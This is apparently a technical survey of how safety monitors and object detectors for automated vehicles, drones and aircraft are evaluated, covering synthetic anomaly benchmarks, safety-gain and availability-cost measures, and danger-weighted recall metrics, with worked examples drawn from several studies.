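*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whole driving systems in the CARLA simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. It has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has an ordinary CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one unfamiliar change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Both routes are rendered, so a rendered look can't explain a difference in how a system drives them.

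The success rate of seven learned driving systems was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the ordinary ones. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

Some of the failures were in perception. Pigs and crocodiles often went undetected or were misclassified, while animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, were more likely to trigger the right response. TransFuser++, which uses lidar, drew no box around a large obstacle that was plainly visible in its lidar data. Many of the new obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's usual 3D models, so unfamiliar graphics are a less likely cause.

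An anomaly detector would not have prevented all the collisions. When vehicles blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true position of every object from the simulator, did even worse on blocked roads, with its combined score for driving quality and success falling by 69.5%. These systems had learned what to do in CARLA's standard scenarios and had no fallback for others.

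Gerstenecker and colleagues call robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. This seems right for the general ability to stop at an obstacle, but a system trained on real images could also fail in CARLA because of the graphics. The route pairs would also suit tests of monitors, since the two routes are identical apart from the anomaly and alarms on the ordinary route are false alarms.

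### Checking a synthetic test against reality

A developer who wants to use synthetic anomalies can measure how much of the result comes from the tool that made them:

1. Paste or inpaint known objects, such as cars, with exactly the same tool and settings, and count how often the detector flags them.
2. Apply the tool without adding an object, for instance by cutting out a car and pasting it back in the same place, or by inpainting empty road over empty road.
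3. Film real objects on a street, film the same street without them, and insert pictures of the same objects at the same positions and sizes.
4. Run several detectors on both versions, each with a threshold set on ordinary frames, and compare their miss rates and their order.
5. Report the differences next to the synthetic results.

Suppose the first step gives these invented figures:

| Object | Share flagged |
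|---|---|
| Car already in the frame | 5% |
| Pasted car | 60% |
| Pasted dog | 90% |

Pasting alone raises the rate for cars by 55 points, so only 30 points of the 90% rate for dogs are evidence that the detector responds to the dog.

The known objects have to go through the same process as the unknown ones. Fishyscapes Web has included pasted cars, people and other known objects since January 2020. Adding them did not change the feature-based scores, which its makers take as a sign that the improved blending had fixed the earlier problem. But the known objects come from Cityscapes itself and skip the random placement and colour adjustment, so they can't reveal any traces those two steps leave.

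For the third and fourth steps, suppose a developer has 100 matched pairs:

| | Flagged in the synthetic frame | Missed in the synthetic frame |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the real frame | 60 | 5 |
| Missed in the real frame | 25 | 10 |

The detection rate is 85% on synthetic objects and 65% on real ones, so the synthetic test overestimates detection of real objects by 20 points. The developer can't subtract 20 points from every future result, because the gap varies with the detector and its training. In the June edition of Fishyscapes Web, the gap between pasted and real objects was 23 points for the Bayesian network and close to zero for the density scores. The gap also changed for Mask2Anomaly after extra training, so the developer has to repeat the comparison after retraining a detector.

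### Known mechanisms and unknown objects

Synthesis works best when the developer knows the physical cause of an anomaly. If a car turns at 20 degrees a second and its camera exposes each frame for 10 milliseconds, the view shifts by 0.2 degrees during the exposure. At 32 pixels per degree, distant objects blur across about six pixels. The developer can apply blurs of one to twenty pixels to ordinary frames, find the length at which the network starts to miss pedestrians, and check that the detector flags the problem at a shorter length. A few recordings from real turns can confirm that the artificial blur behaves like real blur. This approach also suits dead pixels and a defocused lens, since a few measurable numbers describe each fault.

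Nobody can describe an object they haven't thought of, so generated anomalies include only the kinds of object that someone listed. The detection rate is an average over that list, whether it has 93 kinds of object or 9,300. Diffusion models also learn from existing pictures, so they probably draw a typical sofa better than a torn tarpaulin wrapped around a branch. Generating more images reduces the random error in the average but doesn't make the list more like what falls onto roads.

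Misses on synthetic anomalies can still be informative. If a detector overlooks a pasted dog despite its hard edges and wrong lighting, there is little reason to trust it with a real one. Developers can therefore use synthetic objects to search for weaknesses, then stage the worst cases with real objects and film them.

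## Scoring a monitor by the hazard it removes

A developer who knows how often a monitor detects a network's errors still doesn't know how much safer the monitor makes the car, because that depends on what the car would have done without the flag and what it does in response to it. Flagging a missed pedestrian on the far pavement prevents no harm, and a false flag that makes the car brake hard on a motorway creates a danger.

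*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that compare what happens with and without the monitor. **Safety gain** is the hazard the monitor removes, **residual hazard** is the hazard remaining, and **availability cost** is the useful operation lost.

### From one prediction to three measures

Suppose a perception model $f$ processes the input $x_t$ at time $t$. The system acts on the result, and the world passes through the states $z_{t+1}, \dots, z_T$. Each state has a safety reward $r^S$, which is very low for a collision, and a mission reward $r^M$, which measures progress towards the system's goal. Adding up the rewards gives a safety return and a mission return for the prediction:

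$$R^S_f(x_t) = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^S(z_k \mid f(x_t)), \qquad R^M_f(x_t) = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^M(z_k \mid f(x_t))$$

With a monitor $m$, the system may react to a flag and reach different states, so the returns become $R^S_{(f,m)}$ and $R^M_{(f,m)}$. Let $f^*$ be a perception model that is always right, and $p(x)$ the probability of input $x$ within the operational design domain (ODD) $\mathcal{D}$. Then

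$$SG = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$RH = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$AC = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

Adding the first two cancels the return of the monitored system:

$$SG + RH = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big)\,dx$$

The right side is the unmonitored hazard, which does not depend on the monitor. Two monitors tested on the same network and data must therefore have the same sum of gain and residual hazard, which is a useful check on published results. The gain can be negative, which means the monitor makes the system more dangerous.

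Guerin and colleagues assume that the system behaves safely whenever its perception is perfect. But in simulated tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, one driving system was given the true position of every object and still failed on blocked roads. A collision that occurs despite perfect perception counts neither as gain nor as residual hazard, so accidents could still happen even if the residual hazard were zero.

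Nobody can compute the integrals for a real car, because the ODD has no complete mathematical description and the future states are uncertain. Developers can instead average over $n$ labelled test inputs, using approximate returns $\hat{R}$:

$$\widehat{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{R}^S_{(f,m)}(x_i) - \hat{R}^S_f(x_i)\big)$$

The other two estimates have the same form. The developer has to decide how to approximate the returns, and this choice can change the result completely.

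### When every error counts the same

The simplest choice sets the safety return to 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and to 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the model is right and the monitor raises a flag, and 1 otherwise. The gain is then the share of all inputs that are errors with a flag, the residual hazard is the share that are errors without one, and the cost is the share that are correct answers with a flag. If $e$ is the model's error rate,

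$$\frac{SG}{e} = \text{recall}, \qquad \frac{RH}{e} = \text{miss rate}, \qquad \frac{AC}{1-e} = \text{false positive rate}$$

Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor flags 70 of those and 90 of the 900 it gets right. The gain is 0.07, the residual hazard is 0.03 and the cost is 0.09. The monitor's recall is 70% and its false positive rate is 10%.

An OOD benchmark fits the same scheme if "OOD" replaces "wrong". However, Guerin and colleagues point out that counting errors treats them all as equally dangerous. For a network that reads road signs, mistaking a limit of 30 for a limit of 20 would count as much as mistaking a stop sign for a limit of 30.

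The measures also make it easy to compare a monitor with chance. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, a monitor that flags a random share $q$ has a gain of $qe$ and a cost of $q(1-e)$. Guerin and colleagues tested monitors on CIFAR-10 images, half of them with altered brightness, and the classifier was wrong on 32.5% of the images. One monitor, which looked for unusual features inside the classifier, had a gain of 0.074 and a cost of 0.154, so it flagged 22.8% of the images. Flagging the same share at random would also have gained 0.074. A second monitor, which used the features of a separate autoencoder, had a gain of 0.184, compared with 0.158 for random flags, but its cost was 0.304.

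### Braking for a pedestrian in a simulator

Guerin and colleagues then compared two ways of scoring a monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. A car drives along a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector predicts boxes around pedestrians, and the car stops when a box overlaps a danger zone in front of it. The monitor flags low-contrast images and boxes that appear implausibly, such as suddenly, and a flag also stops the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, damaging the camera images with smoke, sun flare, missing blocks of pixels and nine other effects, most at several strengths.

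They first scored every frame separately, counting any missed object or false detection as an error. They then scored the whole drive, with a penalty for hitting the pedestrian and a reward for every frame in which the car was moving.

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

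The monitor catches 76% of the wrong frames and flags only 9% of the correct ones under the first method. The second method gives an unmonitored hazard of 0.15, so about eight of the 53 runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented about four of these collisions but eliminated 80% of the driving time.

The loss is so much higher because a run lasts 220 frames and the first alarm ends it. If a monitor flagged 9% of correct frames independently, the first false alarm would come after about a dozen frames. In practice false alarms cluster, but a single early one still loses the rest of the run.

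The gain may also be misleading, because any alarm stops the car for good and some collisions may be prevented by alarms raised long before the pedestrian appeared. A monitor that raised an alarm in the first frame of every run would prevent every collision, with a cost score of about 1.

Two simplifications bias the results in opposite directions. The car never restarts, although a real one could drive on after a false alarm, so the penalty for false alarms is probably too high. The car also stops instantly, so the gain is too high because it counts an alarm just before the collision as a success, even though a real car would still hit the pedestrian.

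### When rejecting a landing site makes a drone less safe

A false alarm can also endanger people directly. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, built a system for drones that have to land in a city after a failure. It works in four steps:

1. The drone takes a picture from about 50 metres up, and a segmentation network labels a shrunken copy of it.
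2. The software finds possible landing zones without roads, buildings or cars, and ranks them.
3. The monitor runs the network again on the best zone at full resolution. If a road, building or car now appears, it rejects the zone and checks the next one.
4. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

To score a landing, the researchers gave a hazard of 1 to any zone that actually contains a road, building or car. Other zones range from 0 for grass to 0.5 for trees, which may hide something. The safety gain is how much the monitor reduces the hazard of the chosen zone, on average.

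If the best zone is grass and the monitor wrongly rejects it, the gain is −0.5 when the drone lands in trees instead and −1 when it parachutes onto a road. Correctly rejecting a road gains nothing if the drone ends up on another road.

The table shows this effect in 70 aerial pictures, each tested clean and with five kinds of damage.

| Images | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain |
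|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.099 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Faulty pixels | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.087 |

The monitor had its best recall but its smallest gain under motion blur, where it rejected half the safe zones. A more cautious version, which also rejected zones with uncertain labels, showed the same trade-off. With shifted pixels, it raised recall from 70% to 81% but lowered the gain from 0.134 to 0.053. The extra caution helped only with changed brightness.

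Another version ran the network repeatedly to estimate its uncertainty. On clean images, this raised the gain from 0.144 to 0.148 and the monitoring time from 2 to 35 seconds. The hazard score doesn't include this delay, which could matter a great deal when a drone is failing.

Guerin and colleagues scored the same monitor on all 420 images. Its safety gain was 0.805 for rejecting unsafe zones but only 0.108 for the landing zone finally chosen, with residual hazards of 0.195 and 0.212 respectively. They conclude that treating the monitor as an ordinary classifier is much too optimistic because it ignores the harm done by rejecting good zones.

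The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference, though. The first pair of figures adds up to 1 because they are the recall and miss rate among unsafe zones. The second pair measures the average hazard of a landing and adds up to 0.320, so the monitor removed 34% of the hazard it could have removed, compared with a recall of 80.5%. The two residual hazards are also on different scales, so their similarity means little.

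### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the three measures to compare monitors for a network that locates the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Each monitor looks for a different problem:

- The operating-conditions monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude from other instruments. It rejects a picture taken outside the planned approach, for example from more than three nautical miles away or with the aircraft banked by more than 10 degrees.
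- The input monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects a picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model monitor stores the ranges of logits that the network produced for correct detections in training, and rejects detections outside them. This is a form of out-of-model-scope detection.

The test set had 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen. A picture counted as an error if the predicted box did not closely match the true one or if the network predicted an extra box. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures, so the hazard without a monitor was 0.202. The last column is calculated from the published gains and costs.

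| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected pictures that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Operating conditions and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors remove about half the hazard, at a cost of 0.311. But they reject 40.8% of the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would remove 40.8% of the hazard, a gain of 0.082. Only the model monitor is clearly better than chance. Adding the input monitor to the other two rejects another 13% of the pictures. About 18% of these are errors, the same share as among all the pictures the other two had accepted.

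The monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Random monitors would also have nearly additive gains, because they seldom reject the same pictures.

The scoring unfairly penalizes the operating-conditions monitor for rejecting correct answers outside the planned approach. The safety argument does not cover the network there, so the system should reject the network's answer even when it is right. Without a penalty for these rejections, the total cost would fall from 0.311 to about 0.15.

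The input monitor did better when the researchers damaged the pictures.

| Damage | Unmonitored hazard | Input monitor: gain | Input monitor: cost | Model monitor: gain | Model monitor: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
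| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

A monitor rejects everything when its gain and cost add up to 1. The input monitor does this under heavy noise, where the network is usually wrong, and nearly does so under light noise, where the network is right on 68% of the pictures. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because this kind of damage is rare. These rates are better justified for fog, since the stated operating conditions require clear weather.

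However, four image properties are not enough to catch errors under every kind of damage. Under medium frosted blur, the input monitor rejected 19% of the pictures but caught only 16% of the errors, slightly worse than chance.

The model monitor did much worse than chance under heavy noise. It rejected 13% of the pictures, and the network was wrong on only 36% of those, compared with 82% of all the pictures. This monitor checks the boxes that the network draws, so if noise makes the network miss the runway, there is probably no box to check. For the same reason, tests of object detectors overlook objects that the detectors ignore.

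Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems. They scored each picture separately, so their results don't account for what happens after a rejection. Rejecting two in five pictures may do little harm if the aircraft can wait for the next one, but hardly any aircraft would land if every rejection meant abandoning the landing.

### What a developer has to supply

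All three measures are averages over the test inputs, so they depend on the mix of inputs as well as on the monitor. The input monitor's gain was 0.041 on clean pictures of runways and 0.816 under heavy noise. If one picture in 1,000 had heavy noise and the rest were clean, the monitor's gain would be 0.042. In the drone test, five in six pictures were damaged. That mix is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of the average benefit in use. Guerin and colleagues assume that their test sets are representative, and acknowledge that a developer would have to justify this.

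The safety gain also compares two outcomes, only one of which can happen on a real road, so developers need a model of how the system and everyone around it would react. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), a study of automatic emergency braking, replays recorded accidents. The car follows the recording until the system brakes, and a simulation takes over from there, while all other road users continue as recorded. The replay can show whether the car would have avoided the original collision, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

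Including the missing reactions could show that a monitor adds hazard rather than removing it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that hard braking on a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash, which is common in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to the driver can also be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction.

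Some collisions are unavoidable whatever the monitor does, so two recent studies count only those that braking could still prevent. *Dual Stress* (2026), which tests a monitor for robot navigation, found 309 such collisions in 2,000 simulated scenarios. At least one of the monitor's two alarm scores gave a timely warning in 231 of them, or 75%. Each score on its own raised false alarms in 10% of harmless cases, but the study did not tune the combination to the same limit.

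The monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a braking car ahead. But only 18 cases in that test required no braking, and the monitor braked in four of them, so the test provides very little evidence about how often it brakes unnecessarily.

Developers also have to assign numbers to hazards, which involves judgements that others may not share. In the drone's score, landing among people counts as less hazardous than landing in trees because the drone comes down by parachute. A city authority might disagree, and swapping the two values could change which monitor scores best.

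Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, show how much the measured hazard can depend on which missed objects count. They tested monitors for an object detector on real road images from BDD100K. The hazard without a monitor was between 0.4 and 0.5 when every missed object counted, but about 0.005, or roughly a dozen images, when only a missed stationary car in the path ahead counted.

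By the stricter definition, the monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose had a gain of zero and a cost of 0.032. They argue that there was little hazard left to remove and emphasise the low cost, but a monitor that never raised a flag would have had the same gain and a cost of zero. A neural network used as a monitor had a gain of 0.0048 and a cost of 0.77. Gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for all five monitors, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057, so small differences between the monitors are not reliable.

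*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) suggests identifying harmful errors by regret instead of assigning a hazard to each error type. Regret is how much worse the robot's decision was than the best one in hindsight. Wrongly predicting that a parked car will turn causes no regret if the robot would have driven the same way with a correct prediction. This method still requires a way to score decisions, and a decision with high regret may be inefficient rather than dangerous.

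Even a carefully measured gain applies only to the system tested. Terrosi and colleagues paired one monitor with five successive versions of a learned driving system in CARLA. The monitor used lidar to detect imminent collisions and brake. The table compares results for the second and fifth versions, averaged over four levels of traffic.

| Crashes per kilometre | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
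| Without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Prevented by the monitor | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| With the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

More training made the driving system safer on its own but made the monitored car more dangerous. Version 5 learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. In the lightest traffic, the share of crashes the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. A developer who measured this share with version 2 and assumed it still held would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5, 39% below the actual rate.

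These cars were far worse than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur. It is still a good reason to retest the network and monitor together after every retraining, even if the monitor has not changed.

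## Weighting missed objects by the danger they pose

Measuring safety gain requires a model of what the car would have done. It is simpler to weight each missed object by the danger it poses, but the usual metrics don't do this. Missing a crate in the lane ahead lowers recall and average precision (AP) as much as missing one behind a fence, and a low unfamiliarity score for either crate lowers AUROC by the same amount. Pixel metrics give nearer objects more weight, but a crate 10 metres away behind the fence then counts four times as much as one 20 metres away in the lane. Component metrics give the two crates equal weight.

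### A simple weighted recall

One measure of danger is how hard the car has to brake to avoid the object. Suppose the object is at distance $R$, the car approaches it at a relative speed of $\Delta v$, and the system takes $t_r$ to react. The car uses up $\Delta v\,t_r$ of the gap before it brakes and has to lose its relative speed over the rest, so the required braking is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

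An object outside the car's path has $a = 0$. With these values as weights,

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} a_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} a_i}$$

The table applies this to five unknown objects, each in a different frame. The car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and reacts in 0.3 seconds.

| Unknown object | Time to collision | Required braking | Detector J | Detector K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
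| Crate in the lane, 20 m ahead | 1.3 s | 7.3 m/s² | Missed | Found |
| Dog standing in the lane, 40 m ahead | 2.7 s | 3.2 m/s² | Found | Found |
| Trailer rolling ahead at 10 m/s, 30 m away | 6.0 s | 0.4 m/s² | Found | Missed |
| Crate behind a fence | None | 0 | Found | Missed |
| Bin on the pavement | None | 0 | Found | Missed |

Detector J has a recall of 80% and detector K only 40%, but their weighted recalls are 33% and 96%. Weighting by the inverse of the time to collision instead gives 42% and 87%, so K still scores higher.

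A detector that flags everything would have a weighted recall of 100%, so weighted recall needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, pair it with a weighted precision. Their weights depend on an object's distance and on how closely and how soon it would pass the car if both kept their velocity. They compared nine detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset, and in several settings their ranking put a different detector first than the standard ranking did. Weighting can therefore change which detector is chosen, but the comparison does not show that the new choice is safer.

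### Comparing weighted scores with collisions

To find out which ranking is right, researchers have to test the detectors in a driving system. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors with the same planner in the CARLA simulator. The correlation between AP and the number of collisions was 0.903 in magnitude, and weighting AP by inverse distance raised it to 0.955. The weighting lowered the correlation with CARLA's overall driving score, because it favours cautious detectors, with which the car completes less of the route.

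They also tested a planner-centric metric, which measures how far the planned path moves when the planner receives the detector's boxes instead of the true ones. This metric should automatically ignore irrelevant objects, but its correlation with collisions was only 0.770. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, found that people sided with a different planner-centric metric in 79% of the scenes where it disagreed with standard metrics. So agreement with human judgement is not enough to show that such a metric predicts collisions.

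Schreier and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here for weighting by distance, but the gain is small and comes from one planner. Half of their detectors had completed only half their training, which probably made good and bad ones easy to tell apart even without weights.

### Braking effort

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score missed objects and phantom objects separately. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the hardest braking a missed object would have required at any moment while the detector missed it. False speed reduction (FSR) is the average braking that a phantom object would require, multiplied by how long it lasts:

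$$\text{MDR} = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{missed frames}} a_i, \qquad \text{FSR} = T_{\text{phantom}} \cdot \bar{a}$$

Taking the maximum gives earlier detection a better score. At 15 m/s, a detector that first detects the crate at 40 metres has an MDR of about 3.2 m/s², compared with 7.3 m/s² for one that first detects it at 20 metres.

On nuScenes, between 70% and 84% of the missed objects had an MDR below 2 m/s², which the paper classes as safe. CenterPoint produced more phantom cars there than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its total FSR was a third lower because AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT had the lower total FSR. The highest FSR for a single phantom was 200 m/s (720 km/h), so FSR does not represent a speed that a car would actually lose.

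MDR has a more serious problem. Before scoring an object, Kaul and colleagues check whether it could collide with the car within five seconds, but the check does not take lanes into account. About 90% of the missed cars with an MDR of at least 4 m/s² were not in the car's path, and their median sideways distance was over 20 metres. A stricter check, which only extends the current motion, reduces the number of such critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it could exclude a car that is about to turn.

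The study did not compare either metric with collisions. Its authors recommend them for finding failures worth inspecting and not for safety certification.

### Objects and lanes together

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers for each missed object. Criticality $c$ reflects how soon or how closely it will meet the car, and severity $I$ how bad a collision would be. The part of the criticality that depends on time to collision (TTC) is

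$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(\text{TTC} - 2.5)}}$$

with TTC in seconds, so it is 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For pedestrians it depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age, and for vehicles on relative speed and the direction of impact. With $w = c \cdot I$ for a missed object and, presumably, zero for a detected one, the object score is

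$$S_{\text{obj}} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} c_i}$$

The factor of 16 applies to the worst miss. If three objects all have a criticality of 1 and the detector misses one with a severity of 0.8, recall is 67% but the score is 0.39.

EPSM combines this with a score for lane detection, because a car that misjudges its lane may steer into an object it has missed:

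$$S = 1 - \left(\frac{(1-S_{\text{obj}})^5 + (1-S_{\text{lane}})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

The fifth powers make the result depend mostly on the worse score, so perfect object detection with a lane score of zero gives a result of 0.13. A final adjustment lowers the result if a missed object lies inside the detected lane.

The test used 159 accidents from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset, and artificial sensor models that make random errors. In one accident, the detector never reports the car that comes from the left and hits the test vehicle. The object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. EPSM therefore differs from F1 in a case where it should. But all 159 recordings end in a collision whatever the detector does, so this test can't show that a low score predicts a collision.

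### Boxes in the wrong place

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, weight errors in the position of detected objects. If the box around a truck is two metres too far away, the car may brake too late, while a box two metres too close is usually harmless. Their USC score multiplies the share of the true object that the predicted box covers, as seen from the car, by a distance ratio:

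$$\text{USC} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|} \times \left(\prod_{k=1}^{3} \min\Big(1, \frac{d^G_k}{d^P_k}\Big)\right)^{1/3}$$

$P$ and $G$ are the predicted and true boxes in the image, and the $d_k$ are the distances to the nearest, leftmost and rightmost points of each box. For a truck 20 metres away, the second factor is about 0.91 if the detector places the truck at 22 metres and 1 if the detector places it at 18 metres.

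This score does have evidence from collisions. In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) put 12 camera detectors through 100 simulated parking runs each. In each run, a pedestrian crosses and the car brakes fully for any object detected within braking range. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mean AP, 0.806 for the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, and 0.925 for the average of the nuScenes score and USC. With 12 detectors, the 95% confidence interval around 0.806 runs from about 0.43 to 0.94, so some of the average's lead may be luck. Ten of the 12 were also fine-tuned versions of the same detector.

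In the 2026 study, the researchers also changed the training of SparseDrive, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path, to put more weight on the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who looked only at the detection score would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. However, these collisions are overlaps between planned paths and recorded traffic that can't react, and the difference is about three in 10,000. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found in simulation that errors on recorded data predict actual driving even less well than earlier studies had reported.

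### What is missing for unknown objects

All these scores need a labelled position for each object, and most also need its speed. EPSM also needs the object's class to choose an accident model. But most camera datasets of anomalies label only the pixels each anomaly covers.

The danger an object poses depends on what it is, as well as on its position and speed. An empty carton and a concrete block, both 60 cm wide, require the same braking to avoid. If a 1,500 kg car hits one at 50 km/h and pushes it along, the car slows by about 0.03 km/h for a 1 kg carton and 12.5 km/h for a 500 kg block. Mass alone doesn't determine the danger either, since a light steel rod can go through a windscreen.

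Movement is just as uncertain. A dog standing on the kerb gets no weight if the formula assumes that it will stay there. EPSM sets a pedestrian's criticality to 1 within the distance they can walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres. A dog running at 8 m/s could cover 32 metres in that time, but a benchmark can't choose that radius without knowing that the object is a dog.

The weight should also depend on the type of error, since a dog labelled as a pedestrian may still make the car brake.

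### Adding weights to anomaly benchmarks

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) notes that size and material affect how hazardous an object is, and it leaves objects less than 5 cm high out of its results. This crudely gives them a weight of zero, which seems too low for a piece of metal that could burst a tyre. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Lost and Found's labels also separate humans, "random hazards", "random non-hazards" and "emotional hazards" such as animals and toys. Distances can be calculated from the stereo images, although a one-pixel error in matching them shifts an object's estimated position by about 0.8 metres at 20 metres and 5 metres at 50.

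A benchmark with such data could add weights as follows:

1. Take each object's distance from lidar, stereo images or the recording notes, and mark the corridor the car will drive through.
2. Calculate the required braking at a few fixed speeds, such as 30, 50 and 100 km/h, because staged recordings are often slow.
3. Ask annotators to sort objects into a few levels of severity, from safe to drive over to likely to kill someone, and to choose the higher level when they can't tell.
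4. Score each object once, by the braking still required when the detector first flags it.
5. Publish plain recall, weighted recall and the false alarm rate together.

Human reactions could provide a check on the weights. *COOOL* (2024) is a benchmark of dashcam videos with rare hazards, and *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the benchmark's labels include the frame in which the driver started to brake or steer away. If the weights rank the object that made the driver brake below everything else in view, they should be reexamined. But most reactions occur with three potential hazards present, so it may be unclear which one the driver reacted to, and drivers also brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

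### Objections to weighting

The same miss can be harmless to one car and dangerous to another, depending on each car's speed and planner. An object first flagged at 20 metres requires braking of 2.0 m/s² at 30 km/h but 6.1 m/s² at 50 km/h. In one scene from Kaul and colleagues, the braking required for a missed car in the lane ahead reached their cap of 10 m/s², although a gentle lane change would have avoided the car. If results are reported at several fixed speeds, a developer can use those for the relevant speed. Assuming that the car brakes rather than changes lanes is a cautious default, because the next lane may not be free.

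Someone could also choose the formula that makes their system look best. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares several formulas with its own labels of which simulated objects were critical. Of the objects selected by time to collision, 99% were critical, but the formula found only 8% of all critical objects and 3% of critical pedestrians. A related formula, time to accident, found 97% of the critical objects, but only 8% of its selections were critical. The labels are partly based on older formulas because there is no standard definition of a critical object.

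The choice also affects how a single system is rated. On the simulated accidents, EPSM's object score averaged 0.697, while the metric from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) averaged 0.510. On the EPSM paper's scale, the first score is "good" and the second is "bad".

Benchmark organisers can limit this by publishing the weights before anyone submits results. They can also report how far the weights would have to change to reverse a ranking. In the example with five objects, K beats J whenever the crate in the lane has a greater weight than the trailer, the fenced crate and the bin combined. Few people would dispute that weighting, even if they disagreed with the braking formula.

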